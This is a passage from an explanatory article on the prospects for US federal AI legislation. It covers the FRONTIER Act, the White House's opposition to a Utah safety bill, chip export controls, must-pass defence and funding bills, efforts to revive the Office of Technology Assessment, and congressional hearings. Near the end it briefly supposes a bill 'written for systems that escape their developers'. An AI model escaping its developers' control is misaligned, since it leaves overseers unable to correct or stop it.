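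Trump has not said how he would treat each bill, but his administration opposed a bill much like the FRONTIER Act in Utah, a Republican state. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, although voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

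### What could pass

With these numbers, measures that already have support in both parties are more likely to pass. Wiblin thinks some, such as protecting models from Chinese theft and tightening chip export controls, could win 70 or more Senate votes. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. These are his guesses, since most of these measures have not come to a vote.

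At the end of November, chip export controls had the best chance of passing. After a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia over suspected Chinese espionage, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding them to the annual defence bill. The case for these controls is more about rivalry with China than the safety of American models, so they could pass without improving the FRONTIER Act's chances.

The defence bill and the bills that fund the government are "must-pass" legislation because a veto could leave the armed forces or federal agencies without money. Leaders of both parties therefore bargain over what else to include. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried this route twice in 2025. Safety groups could also use it, for example to fund the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The route suits short provisions better than a complete regulatory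 system, because negotiators can add a paragraph on incident reports without renegotiating the rest of the bill.

Such bargaining often ends in a hurry, when committee staff need wording that a lawyer has already checked. Congress has had little technical help of its own since the mid-1990s, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. With about two months left in the session, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the office, but it specified no funding, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. In the meantime, staff will accept drafts from outsiders. A group with three employees and a well-drafted clause can then help as much as a large company, but the company is more likely to know when the negotiators are meeting and to have a lobbyist they will call back.

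Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer most of Casar's questions in 2026, but Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January. Testimony under oath could also give legislators the evidence they lacked when they wrote the current bills.

Wiblin does not think any of this will be enough. He expects that only another shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation, could change Trump's mind or produce a majority able to override him. He therefore wants some advocates to draft strong legislation now, while they have time to get it right, and to be ready to work without rest in the days after a shock. The *Exxon Valdez* case supports having a bill ready, but nobody knows what the next shock would be. If a terrorist used an AI system to make a weapon, frightened legislators might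 pass a bill written for systems that escape their developers, even though it might be of little use.

At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA disagreed about preemption but had similar expectations of Congress. Schruers predicted some federal action, though perhaps not a comprehensive law. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within twelve months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign a bill in that time.
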